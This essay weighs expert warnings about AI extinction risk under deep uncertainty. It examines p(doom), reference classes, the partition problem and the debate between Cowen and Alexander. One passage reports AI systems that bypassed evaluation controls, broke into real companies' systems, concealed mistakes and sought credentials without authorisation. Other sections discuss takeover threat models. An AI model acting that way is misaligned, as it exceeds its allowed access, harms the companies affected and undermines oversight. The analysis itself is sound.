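# "No one knows anything" about advanced AI: how much weight expert warnings deserve under deep uncertainty

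## What "no one knows" can mean

Since about 2023, some researchers, including employees of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, have warned that future, more powerful systems could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. Other researchers and some executives, economists and philosophers reject these warnings. Nobody has built such systems yet, and there are no past cases to count, so much of the dispute is about prediction itself. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini trace the main positions on AI's future to beliefs about history and technological change, which no technical fact settles.

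People who agree that no one knows what advanced AI will do draw opposite conclusions from it. Some infer that the people who issue warnings deserve little trust, because anyone who claims to foresee a catastrophe when nobody can foresee where the technology leads is overconfident or has something to sell. Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) comes close to this view, objecting that the AI industry's favourite statistic has no data behind it and distracts from what is really going on. Others infer that people should prepare. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, left Google in 2023 and began to warn about the field's risks. The Next Web (2023) quoted him as saying, "Nobody really knows which is why we should worry now."

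"No one knows" does not by itself imply either "do not listen" or "prepare". The first conclusion also requires assuming that a warning deserves attention only if the person giving it knows, or can at least show how likely the danger is. The second requires assuming that a catastrophe nobody can rule out justifies some precaution. People can reasonably dispute both assumptions.

The premise that no one knows also applies to reassurance. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that there is no chance at all of the world ending in 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*. That is also a forecast, and a more exact one than any Hinton has offered. Readers may discount a warning, letting it move their own estimate less than the speaker's words would suggest. But even if they think a stated 10 per cent is worthless, that doesn't give them a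 reason to say zero.

### AGI, p(doom) and deep uncertainty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. This definition is loose. Fisher and Severini say they have no very precise one in mind, and other writers use higher or lower thresholds, such as matching a leading expert or an average worker. Two people who predict dates ten years apart may therefore not disagree about the technology at all. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from five groups of experts. Every group had brought its estimates forward in recent years, but none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. The review concluded that they neither show that AGI will arrive early nor rule it out.

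P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figure means little unless the person specifies the event and the deadline, and both tend to change when others repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". Shendruk and The Irish Times both gave the deadline as 2030, only about four years away, which made it a much stronger claim.

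In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probabilities, either from the structure of the case, as with dice, or from a long record. Knight's example was champagne. Some bottles burst, but the producer knows roughly what proportion and counts the loss as a cost. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the proportion, because the situation is too unlike any other. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937. He contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, and held that there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability in cases like the last three. He added that people still have to act in such cases, and that they do.

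Later writers on decision-making use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. Rain tomorrow is a matter of risk, because anyone can check whether it rained on about 60 per cent of the days when an app gave a 60 per cent chance. Nobody can run that check on a p(doom). In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) observed that the standard way to test a forecaster, setting a deadline and waiting, does not work well when the forecast is human extinction. Fisher and Severini report that economists also recognise deep uncertainty in any long-range estimate of how a technology like AI will affect the economy, and that one of them, Daron Acemoglu, deliberately limited his own analysis to ten years.

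### Credibility and clout

A speaker has credibility on a subject to the extent that their saying something is evidence that it is true. Clout is the attention and influence a speaker commands, whether or not it reflects credibility. Harford gives a good example of how the two can differ. Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, tried in the early twentieth century to predict the economy with ideas taken from Isaac Newton. The method did not work especially well, but Babson prospered because he heavily advertised his more successful forecasts.

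In the AI debate the two are harder to separate. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement, signed by Hinton and many other well-known researchers, that warned of extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations, responded with proposals for global governance. Fisher and Severini, who describe the episode, object that he presented the statement as the uniform assessment of experts when the experts were deeply divided. His quick response shows that the signatories had influence, but it isn't evidence of whether they were right. Huang has made the same point about Hinton: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). That is fair, and it applies equally to claims by chief executives, including Huang.

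### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that no one knows anything about advanced AI may mean any of the following:

- No one can foresee its long-run effects.
- No one can give a justified probability of catastrophe.
- Every specific scenario is unlikely.
- No one's judgement about it is better than anyone else's.

These are different claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest.

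Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, doubts long-run foresight. Fisher and Severini place her among the "strong" sceptics, who think that nobody can make meaningful long-term predictions about technology, or that shorter-range ones should take priority. The economist Tyler Cowen holds a similar view. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he compared AI with the printing press, whose consequences nobody guessed at the start. Someone with these doubts can still be confident about next year, and Cowen allows that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly.

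The complaint about probabilities is narrower. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of extinction risk because no validated model or method produces them. They think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises a standing panel of experts who forecast AI. They also say they are not accusing the forecasters of trying to mislead. Even if their objection is right, a person without a defensible number may still have reasons for concern, just as a surgeon who cannot estimate the probability of a rare complication may know why to watch for it.

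Cowen also makes the claim about scenarios when he recommends "radical agnosticism" on the ground that each particular future is improbable. Each one may well be improbable, but catastrophe in general may not be, because it could come about in more than one way.

Hardly anyone explicitly defends the last claim, that all judgements are equally good. It tends to be implied in passing. When Cowen lists the people who cannot predict the effects of radical technologies, he includes both the reader's next-door neighbour and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He says only that none of them is good at it, but a reader could easily conclude that they are all equally bad. The difference matters because the claim that all judgements are equal is the only one of the four that would by itself justify ignoring a warning on account of who gives it. It would mean that a researcher who has spent years testing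 AI systems has nothing to add to what a stranger might say. But people can all be ignorant without being equally ignorant. If neither of two people knows how many inhabitants Mongolia has, but one has worked there for ten years and the other cannot find it on a map, nobody would treat their guesses as equal.

The philosopher Justin Weinberg answered Cowen along these lines in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, arguing that speculation is not random or pointless just because we cannot be certain.

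### Two people who admit ignorance

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, is a sharp critic of AI forecasts, but she too thinks some guesses are better than others. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) argued that predictions are never facts and are at best educated guesses, and she called our record with disruptive technologies abysmal. Yet in an interview on The Maybe's podcast episode *Beware the AI Prophets*, she granted that a rain forecast from an app with a good record can be a very good and useful guess.

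Véliz's main argument about AI starts from how widely the forecasts differ. The Irish Times reports that in 2023 nine "expert forecasters" put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. It also reports another study, which drew on 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-range questions) and other experts. That study put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population by the end of this century at 2.1 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 0.38 per cent. Véliz suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but she thinks the larger lesson is that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from the numbers.

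Some of the scatter in these forecasts comes from the questions, which differ in their deadlines and in how many people die. The number of deaths can't explain the gap, because killing a tenth of humanity should be more probable than killing most of it, yet it received the far lower figure. Either the extra century accounts for the gap or the forecasters see the world differently. People who share a good method usually reach similar answers, so the scatter is decent evidence for the claim about justified probabilities, that nobody has a method the others are bound to accept. It isn't evidence that every forecaster is equally far from the truth. If it were, Véliz's own preference for the superforecasters would make no sense. The scatter doesn't support reassurance either, because a reader who concludes that we are clueless has as little ground for Huang's zero as for 30 per cent.

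Hinton has been just as open about his uncertainty. When he predicted in 2023 that AI would overtake human intelligence in five to twenty years, he added that he had little confidence in the range and might be totally wrong. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said in September 2026 that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate of the extinction risk, and in the same answer called 10 per cent not unreasonable.

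Hinton and Véliz disagree less about what people know than their reputations suggest, and both favour some kind of preparation. One thesis of Véliz's book *Prophecy*, according to the University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* (2026), is that a free society needs "not more prediction, but better preparation". They disagree about the effect of frightening guesses. Hinton thinks such guesses should make people cautious. Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over such forecasts itself raises the risk, because frightened people may hand power to whoever promises safety.

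### What people do know

Taken literally, "no one knows anything" is false. Testers can count how many of a set of tasks an AI system completes, and repeat the test with each new model to find a trend. There is also a growing record of incidents. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* lists several from 2026. In July, OpenAI said that models under evaluation had bypassed controls, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 September it disclosed six more cases, in which the systems' actions included concealing mistakes and seeking credentials without authorisation. Google acknowledged that agents built on its Gemini models had gone beyond a cybersecurity test and into the systems of three real companies.

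These reports establish that present systems can break into real computers and that their developers do not always keep them within bounds, but not that any later system could kill everyone or would try. We also can't tell from a trend in capabilities what those capabilities will lead to. Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but they had not asked whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles, which their employer needed to know.

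There is much less evidence about how to control systems far more capable than today's. Hubinger has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, that is, for making AI far more capable than people pursue the goals its makers intend (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). Studying current models may not fill this gap. Fisher and Severini cite an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a detailed understanding of today's AI is not enough to say anything with certainty about an AGI that does not yet exist.

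How societies will respond is at least as hard to predict. Weinberg credited a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article on life in the year 2000 with anticipating video calls and the spread of plastics, but noted that its author didn't foresee how odd it would seem to leave all the shopping and cleaning to "the housewife of 2000". One of Weinberg's readers thought the credit too generous, because the predicted plastics were dishes that would melt down the drain after dinner. Weinberg conceded that people may be as bad at predicting technology as they are at predicting social change.

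Deciding how much weight to give a warning therefore raises several questions, and the answers to the early ones affect the later ones. Is the lack of knowledge a reason to think a catastrophe unlikely, or does it only leave the likelihood open? Can an expert justify a numerical estimate of that likelihood? Have people who make such forecasts earned any trust by their record, and how should their fame, position and financial interests raise or lower that trust? What should an outsider believe when informed people disagree as widely as the forecasters Véliz cites? How much preparation makes sense while the experts still disagree?

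## Does not knowing make catastrophe unlikely?

Few people spell out the inference from "no one can foresee what advanced AI will do" to "it probably won't kill us". Tyler Cowen came close in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and the replies to him show fairly clearly what the inference requires.

Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution begins with the printing press and fossil fuels, two technologies whose effects nobody foresaw. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests it contributed to the Wars of Religion. He would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat".

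Cowen also expects long argument about AI to make people more pessimistic, whether or not the danger is real. He reasons that destroying things is easier than creating them, and also easier to describe. When people start from a blank page, the longer they argue, the harder it gets to see how everything would fit together, while "boom!" stays simple. He thinks long argument also gives them the illusion that they can predict the outcome.

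Tyler Cowen is therefore a radical agnostic. He considers extinction a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and thinks no one should be very impressed that it can be put on a par with the others. He recommends that we "take the plunge", partly because he thinks standing still is not an option. But he also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme, so he evidently does not think the risk is zero.

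His historical examples are a reason to expect surprises, but they don't show that the surprises will be mild. If printing helped to cause the Wars of Religion, then the unforeseen effects of a radical technology can include disasters. He can also judge the printing press in hindsight, weighing the good against the bad, but nobody would be left to do that after extinction.

In his reply to the post, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, doubts that the past was so unpredictable. He argues that someone who saw people master fire could have guessed that they would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals depend on. That forecast came true, but it has no details and is easy to make in hindsight. Mowshowitz only guesses that people in 1440 made good forecasts about printing, and he gives no examples.

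The psychological claim is better, because it gives a reason to suspect that people who have argued about extinction for years have talked themselves into estimates that are too high. But Cowen also says in the post that most of us can't imagine living through radical change, and he calls both the optimists' and the pessimists' responses "copes". People who can't imagine a transformed world will tend to underrate its disasters as well as its benefits, so the two biases push estimates of the risk in opposite directions, and he gives no way to tell which is larger.

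### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because the situation is completely uncertain and we have no idea how it could go, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, so he expected people to survive, but he objected to drawing that conclusion from uncertainty.

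Cowen could fairly object that he never wrote "it will be fine" and that he expected a great deal of disruption. But he also wrote that the good would considerably outweigh the bad, which someone who had no idea how things would go could not say. The editor who introduced Cowen's (2023) post when The Free Press republished it, in the week Geoffrey Hinton left Google, was more consistently agnostic. She wondered whether Hinton was right, or whether people would remember him alongside those who said the typewriter would ruin romance. She wrote, "I don't know. None of us do," and drew no conclusion about how likely the danger was.

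Alexander said he had trouble finding the strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tested three candidates: that things which kill humanity are rare, that extinction is only one of very many possible outcomes, and that nobody has proved the danger.

### Rare compared with what?

Almost nothing has ever threatened to kill everyone, so a person might start from a very low base rate (the frequency of an event in past cases) and require strong evidence before estimating a higher risk. If the future is too uncertain for such evidence, their estimate stays low.

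Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People wouldn't know what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that there was nothing to worry about. There is no base rate for the arrival of such a ship, or of AI more capable than people, because neither has happened before.

Forecasters can estimate the chance of catastrophe from a reference class, a set of somewhat similar cases, but the estimate depends on which set they choose. Alexander offers two. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed humanity, which gives a rate of about 0 per cent. But about a dozen times, a species on the human line gave rise to a more intelligent one, and he says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a rate of about 100 per cent.

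A short record can't really justify either of those extremes. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for short records, adds one imaginary case of each kind to the count. A hundred inventions with no extinctions give 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. Twelve replacements in twelve cases give 13 in 14, or about 93 per cent. The correction is sensible, but it leaves the two answers almost as far apart as before.

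Both classes have faults. The inventions were tools, and the worry about AI is that it might act without a person directing it. Saying that the earlier human species were "wiped out" is too simple, because researchers still argue about why they disappeared, and many people alive today have some Neanderthal ancestry. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to the wider idea that a cleverer species can easily destroy a less clever one. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, the reader argued, but could not easily control or destroy all the mice around them. The reader thought humans dominate because they have a different kind of intelligence, and that having more of the human kind might not give AI a comparable advantage.

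Another candidate is the record of failed predictions. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists popular predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation and global warming. Civilisation has survived so far. The article adds that the reasoning behind each prediction deserves a separate assessment. The list counts against people who are alarmed by every new technology. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Any generation that looks back will therefore find only failed ones, however large the danger was.

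Alexander says his circle calls this exchange of rates "reference class tennis", and that the only way to win is not to play. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise think extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. That may be too strong, because we can still learn something from rough comparisons. But choosing between them means arguing about what AI will be like, especially whether it will resemble a tool or a rival, so an agnostic who picks inventions as the reference class has taken a side in that argument.

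### Counting the outcomes

The second candidate, which is closer to what Cowen wrote, is that extinction must be improbable because it is only one of a great many ways the future could go. Alexander returns to the starship example, where the aliens might want to share their technology, study us, convert us, find uranium for their journey or colonise Venus, or might be long dead. If only one of a hundred such stories ends with everyone dead, and we treat them all as equally likely, the chance of death is 1 per cent. Someone could halve that figure by inventing another hundred harmless stories, even though nothing about the ship would have changed.

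The hidden assumption is that each item on the list is equally likely. This applies what probability theorists call the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to each of several possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for a die because we know that the six faces are alike and that one of them must come up. Possible futures aren't already divided up like this, so someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The resulting probabilities depend on that decision, as the table shows.

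| How someone divides the future | Possibilities | Those in which everyone dies | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or not | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Everyone dies, many die, little changes, life greatly improves | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| A hundred stories, one of them deadly | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| The same hundred, with the deadly one divided into twenty methods of killing | 119 | 20 | about 17% |

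This is the partition problem, and it also affects Alexander's argument. Near the end of his reply, he says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, using the nonsense example "are bloxors greeblic?" He says that anyone who gives a different figure can't claim to rely only on how uncertain the matter is, and has to present a case.

He is right to demand a case, but the 50 per cent is no more neutral than Cowen's distant possibility. It comes from dividing the future in two, as in the first row of the table. John Maynard Keynes illustrated the problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) with a book whose colour nobody has seen. If ignorance makes "the book is red" 50 per cent likely, it does the same for "the book is black" and "the book is blue". At most one of these can be true, so their probabilities can't total more than 100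 per cent, yet they add up to 150. The same problem arises with bloxors once someone suggests that they might be plimmish or dorvic instead.

Alexander's rule for bloxors is reasonable when a statement means nothing to me, because I can't tell it from its denial and so have no reason to favour either. But people understand "AI will kill everyone", and they know some relevant things about computers, companies and governments. Once they use that knowledge, they are no longer totally uncertain, and the rule does not apply. Alexander does not apply it himself. He says he reached his 33 per cent by thinking about the question a lot, so he would have to defend that figure with his reasons, as would anyone who prefers 1 per cent.

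Ignorance alone, then, supports neither number. It might be better to say that a person who is totally ignorant has no probability to report.

### "There is no evidence"

The third candidate is the rule that a claim counts as false until someone proves it. In Alexander's example, people worried at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic that the new coronavirus might spread from person to person. Doctors searched the literature, found that nobody had studied the question, and told them to relax because there was no evidence of such spread. There was no evidence against it either, but the doctors treated "it does not spread" as a default that needed no evidence. The virus turned out to spread very well between people.

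He names no particular doctor and is telling the story for laughs, so it is poor evidence of what health officials said in early 2020. But the mistake he describes is real. A doctor can truthfully say "there is no evidence" either when people have looked and found nothing or when nobody has looked. Suppose spread between people seems as likely as not, and a good study would detect it nine times out of ten if it were happening. If researchers run the study and find nothing, the probability of spread falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, but if nobody runs it, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

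We mostly lack evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction. Nobody has built a system far more capable than people, so both those who are worried and those who aren't would expect us to have survived so far. Tests of existing systems do provide some evidence, and people should become more or less worried depending on the results.

A low estimate can be reasonable even without a study. If nobody has tested whether a drug cures cancer, Alexander assumes that it doesn't, because most things don't, and nobody disputes that base rate.

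It is just as bad to assume that a danger is real until someone disproves it. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten complained of "null hypothesis football", in which each side insists that its own view should stand until the other disproves it. Another pointed out that a fleet of Vogon warships, the demolition crew from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might be on its way to destroy the Earth, and that only rapid progress in AI could save us. We are right to dismiss this, even without evidence that it is false, because someone made it up and nothing we know points towards it. The real dispute is whether warnings about AI are more like the Vogons or more like the virus. The commenter who brought up the Vogons thinks the warnings are like them, since in his view the science behind the warnings is only for show.

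Alexander has since applied the same reasoning to how capable AI will become. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can be extrapolated upwards. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander grants that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, including just below human ability.

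That removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that progress will continue. To argue that it will, he cites the record of recent models. In 2022 critics noted that the models of the time could not reliably add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could, and later models solved much harder problems. Both this record and Pinker's point about observation and experiment are ordinary evidence that can be disputed, so both men are doing more than pointing out how little anyone knows.

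### Why Cowen may still be partly right

Cowen's post contains a better argument than any of the three Alexander tested. Stories of doom are usually detailed, and a detailed story is less likely than it sounds.

Each detail added to a story is another thing that has to be true. If a story has six steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story comes true about 12 per cent of the time. People don't notice this when they judge how likely a story is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Others judged how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two powers then to break off relations. The second group gave higher figures, although their scenario included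 the break in relations and so couldn't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

Extinction stories involve many steps. In one by an Astral Codex Ten reader, an AI gives such good investment advice that companies run by AI come to dominate the economy. It outperforms scientists and politicians at their own work. It cures cancer, everyone lives on generous state payments, and governments all but abolish their armies. One day the power goes off and deliveries stop, and a weapon that nobody understands kills anyone who attacks the data centres. The story could fail at almost every step. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores, and that experts share the biases of everyone else. That seems to me good advice about stories like this one, because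 the probability that every step happens is much lower than the probability of any single step.

But rejecting a story doesn't rule out the danger it illustrates. If governments keep their armies, that story is false, but the AI might still win, or do its harm in some quite different way. Cowen says that all specific scenarios are unlikely, but "AI kills everyone, by whatever route" may not be a specific scenario, since it covers many of them.

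Catastrophe isn't a single possibility in the sense the argument needs, because it could happen by several routes, and their chances add up. Ten routes with a 1 per cent chance each make 10 per cent, if no two can happen together. Forecasters overlooked this when they gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than to a break for any reason, which includes a break after an invasion.

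Mowshowitz builds his reply on the same point. He expects that something smarter and faster than people, able to copy itself and pursuing goals, will by default take control of the future, and he thinks the details of how hardly matter. He thinks good outcomes are the ones that need particular things to go right. This argument avoids the long chain of steps, but it assumes that people will give such systems ambitious goals, that seizing control will be the best means to most of those goals, and that nobody will be able to stop it. He also suggests that real agnosticism would favour doom, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing we value. There he is counting outcomes again, but engineers don't pick arrangements of matter at random, so we can infer little about what they will build from the number of bad ones.

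"By whatever route" has a weakness too, because a person can add routes as easily as Alexander added harmless aliens. Each route needs a reason to think that it has some chance of happening. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental warnings and claim no expertise in AI, calls for people to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe. It also predicts that new risks will look more like old ones than the warners admit. The demand for pathways is fair, but combined with Cowen's it can leave the warners with no acceptable answer, since any pathway they describe is a specific scenario and therefore unlikely, and describing none fails to meet the demand. They can avoid this problem by giving several rough pathways and claiming only modest odds for each.

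Optimistic forecasts can also require several things to happen together. If a good future needs five things to go right, and each has a 95 per cent chance given that the earlier ones have, all five go right about 77 per cent of the time. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this to people who expect a race to build superintelligence to end well. It argues that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that everything they need will happen, so the chance of ruin is at least 10 per cent. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book under discussion does not argue for a 10 per cent chance of ruin. He is right that the book claims more, as its title shows, but a 10 per cent chance would still not be remote.

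The two sides disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special. Cowen thinks societies will muddle through unless many things go wrong, while Mowshowitz thinks they will lose control unless several things go right. Each can make the other's predicted future seem improbable by describing it in more detail. To settle the disagreement, they would have to look at how AI systems and institutions behave.

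### What Cowen has said since

Cowen makes a different argument in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), where he tells people who fear AI to buy put options, which pay out when the market falls. The journalist Tom Chivers had said this would be pointless, because his median expectation is that AI boosts the economy enormously, and in the unlikely case that it kills everyone, nobody collects. Cowen replies that in many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, catastrophe would become visible while investors could still cash in. He says that spending 5,000 or 10,000 a year would be enough. Since few worried people do this, he suspects that deep down they sense "it really won't be that bad after all".

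Yglesias (2026) answered in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off well. That fits Chivers's position, in which the economy booms until late.

Buying puts is also a worse bet than Cowen suggests. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, and that in half of those cases markets would crash early enough for the money to be useful. The puts then have roughly a 0.5 per cent chance each year of paying out because of such a crash. If they cost $10,000 a year, the payout must be about $2 million to break even, leaving aside ordinary crashes, which the price already reflects. People do buy insurance that loses money on average, so buying the puts might still make sense. But not buying them is weak evidence that the person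 is insincere, and even weaker evidence that AI is safe.

It is also a strange argument for an agnostic to make, because it relies on knowing that most of the bad futures would give investors time to sell.

In another August 2026 article, Cowen asked what could stop or significantly slow AI and answered, "Not much." He saw a clear path for further progress. A person can consistently be confident about the technology and agnostic about its effects. But anyone who shares his confidence should think it less likely that AI will stall before it becomes dangerous, which was one of the comfortable possibilities. If someone raises their estimate of the chance of very powerful AI from 50 to 90 per cent and doesn't change their view of what such AI would do, their estimate of the risk from it has to rise by four-fifths.

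### Away from both extremes

Not knowing should mostly change the views of people who are very confident. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the investor and podcaster Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that AI is a game with many players, in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. That might justify a low figure. But he also gives a 5 per cent chance that every human body is discarded for a silicon substrate by the same date, and says that all biological creatures might die. Someone who allows for surprises on that scale has little basis for ruling out one kind completely. He also claims Cowen as an ally, but Cowen considers doom a distant possibility, which means a chance above zero.

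Another problem with a probability of zero is that no evidence can raise it. Under the ordinary rules of probability, new evidence multiplies a person's starting odds, and any multiple of zero is zero. Many people who say "zero" presumably mean only "too small to bother with", and they can avoid this problem by saying so.

At the other end are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky called it obvious in 2022 that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. The AI developer Ben Goertzel accuses the pair of Cowen's mistake in reverse. He agrees that we can't be certain AGI won't lead to extinction, but calls the leap from there to "everybody dies" a tremendous failure of imagination. Clark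 (2025) quotes this passage with approval in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*.

His charge doesn't quite fit, because Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have arguments for their conclusion, and they aren't inferring it from ignorance. But the arguments concern systems nobody has built, so they could contain an error nobody has been able to find, and that possibility ought to lower the two men's confidence.

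Suppose an optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a pessimist puts it at 99 per cent. Each then admits a 10 per cent chance that their whole way of thinking about AI is mistaken, in which case they would fall back on a risk estimate of 10 per cent. The optimist's estimate rises elevenfold, to about 1.1 per cent, and the pessimist's falls to about 90 per cent. If the fallback were 1 per cent instead, the optimist's estimate would rise only to about 0.2 per cent. For someone who starts very low, then, the revised estimate depends mostly on the fallback, which we can't derive from ignorance alone. For the same reason, doubting our astronomy doesn't oblige us to fear the Vogons, because we would have no reason to expect them even if much of it were wrong.

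A low estimate of the risk also has to fit with what the person holding it expects to learn. Someone who puts the risk below 0.5 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that good evidence will some day justify a figure above 5 per cent, because a tenth of 5 per cent is already 0.5 per cent. To keep the low estimate, they have to be fairly sure that no such evidence will turn up, and "no one knows anything" is a bad reason to be sure of that.

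## Can an expert's probability be justified?

Anyone who hears that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone can reasonably ask how that figure was reached. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think people ask this too rarely. If the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe it without seeing their evidence. But people tend to assume that a p(doom) comes from an established method, because most of the probabilities they meet, such as an insurer's, do.

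They hold that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: count similar past cases (induction), work out the answer from a reliable model (deduction), or offer a personal judgement (subjective probability). They argue that there are no similar cases and no reliable model for extinction by AI, and that a personal judgement is worth little without one or the other.

Induction works well for car insurance, because insurers who choose different sets of past accidents might get estimates that differ by only about 20 per cent. It is harder in politics. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons can be useful. They find the ones proposed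 for AI less useful, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, because none of these tells us whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also admit that no reference class is ever simply the correct one, so AI differs from car insurance only in degree. But the difference is large, since Scott Alexander's two classes for AI, major inventions and replaced human species, gave estimates of about 1 per cent and 93 per cent.

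To illustrate deduction, they use a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a human brain, and assuming how many a brain does. Even if both assumptions are right, the estimate wouldn't show whether people could control AGI.

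Other writers divide the danger into layers of protection, all of which must fail before disaster happens. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, warns that the probability given by one such model, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, depends on how the layers are related. Suppose each of four layers has a 50 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is about 6 per cent if they fail independently, but 50 per cent if one weakness would defeat them all. The model helps show what people disagree about, but somebody still has to guess the numbers that go into it.

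That leaves personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower ones from superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation of a kind anyone might offer, such as that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They don't object to such speculation, but they say it doesn't make the forecasters' hunches more credible than anyone else's.

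The two men don't keep to this claim that all judgements are equal. Later in the same essay, they say that anyone who relies on these estimates should prefer those of the forecasting experts, because past research found that trained forecasters did better than specialists. If any of that skill carries over to predicting extinction, some hunches are slightly better than others. It would be safer to say that nobody knows how much of it carries over.

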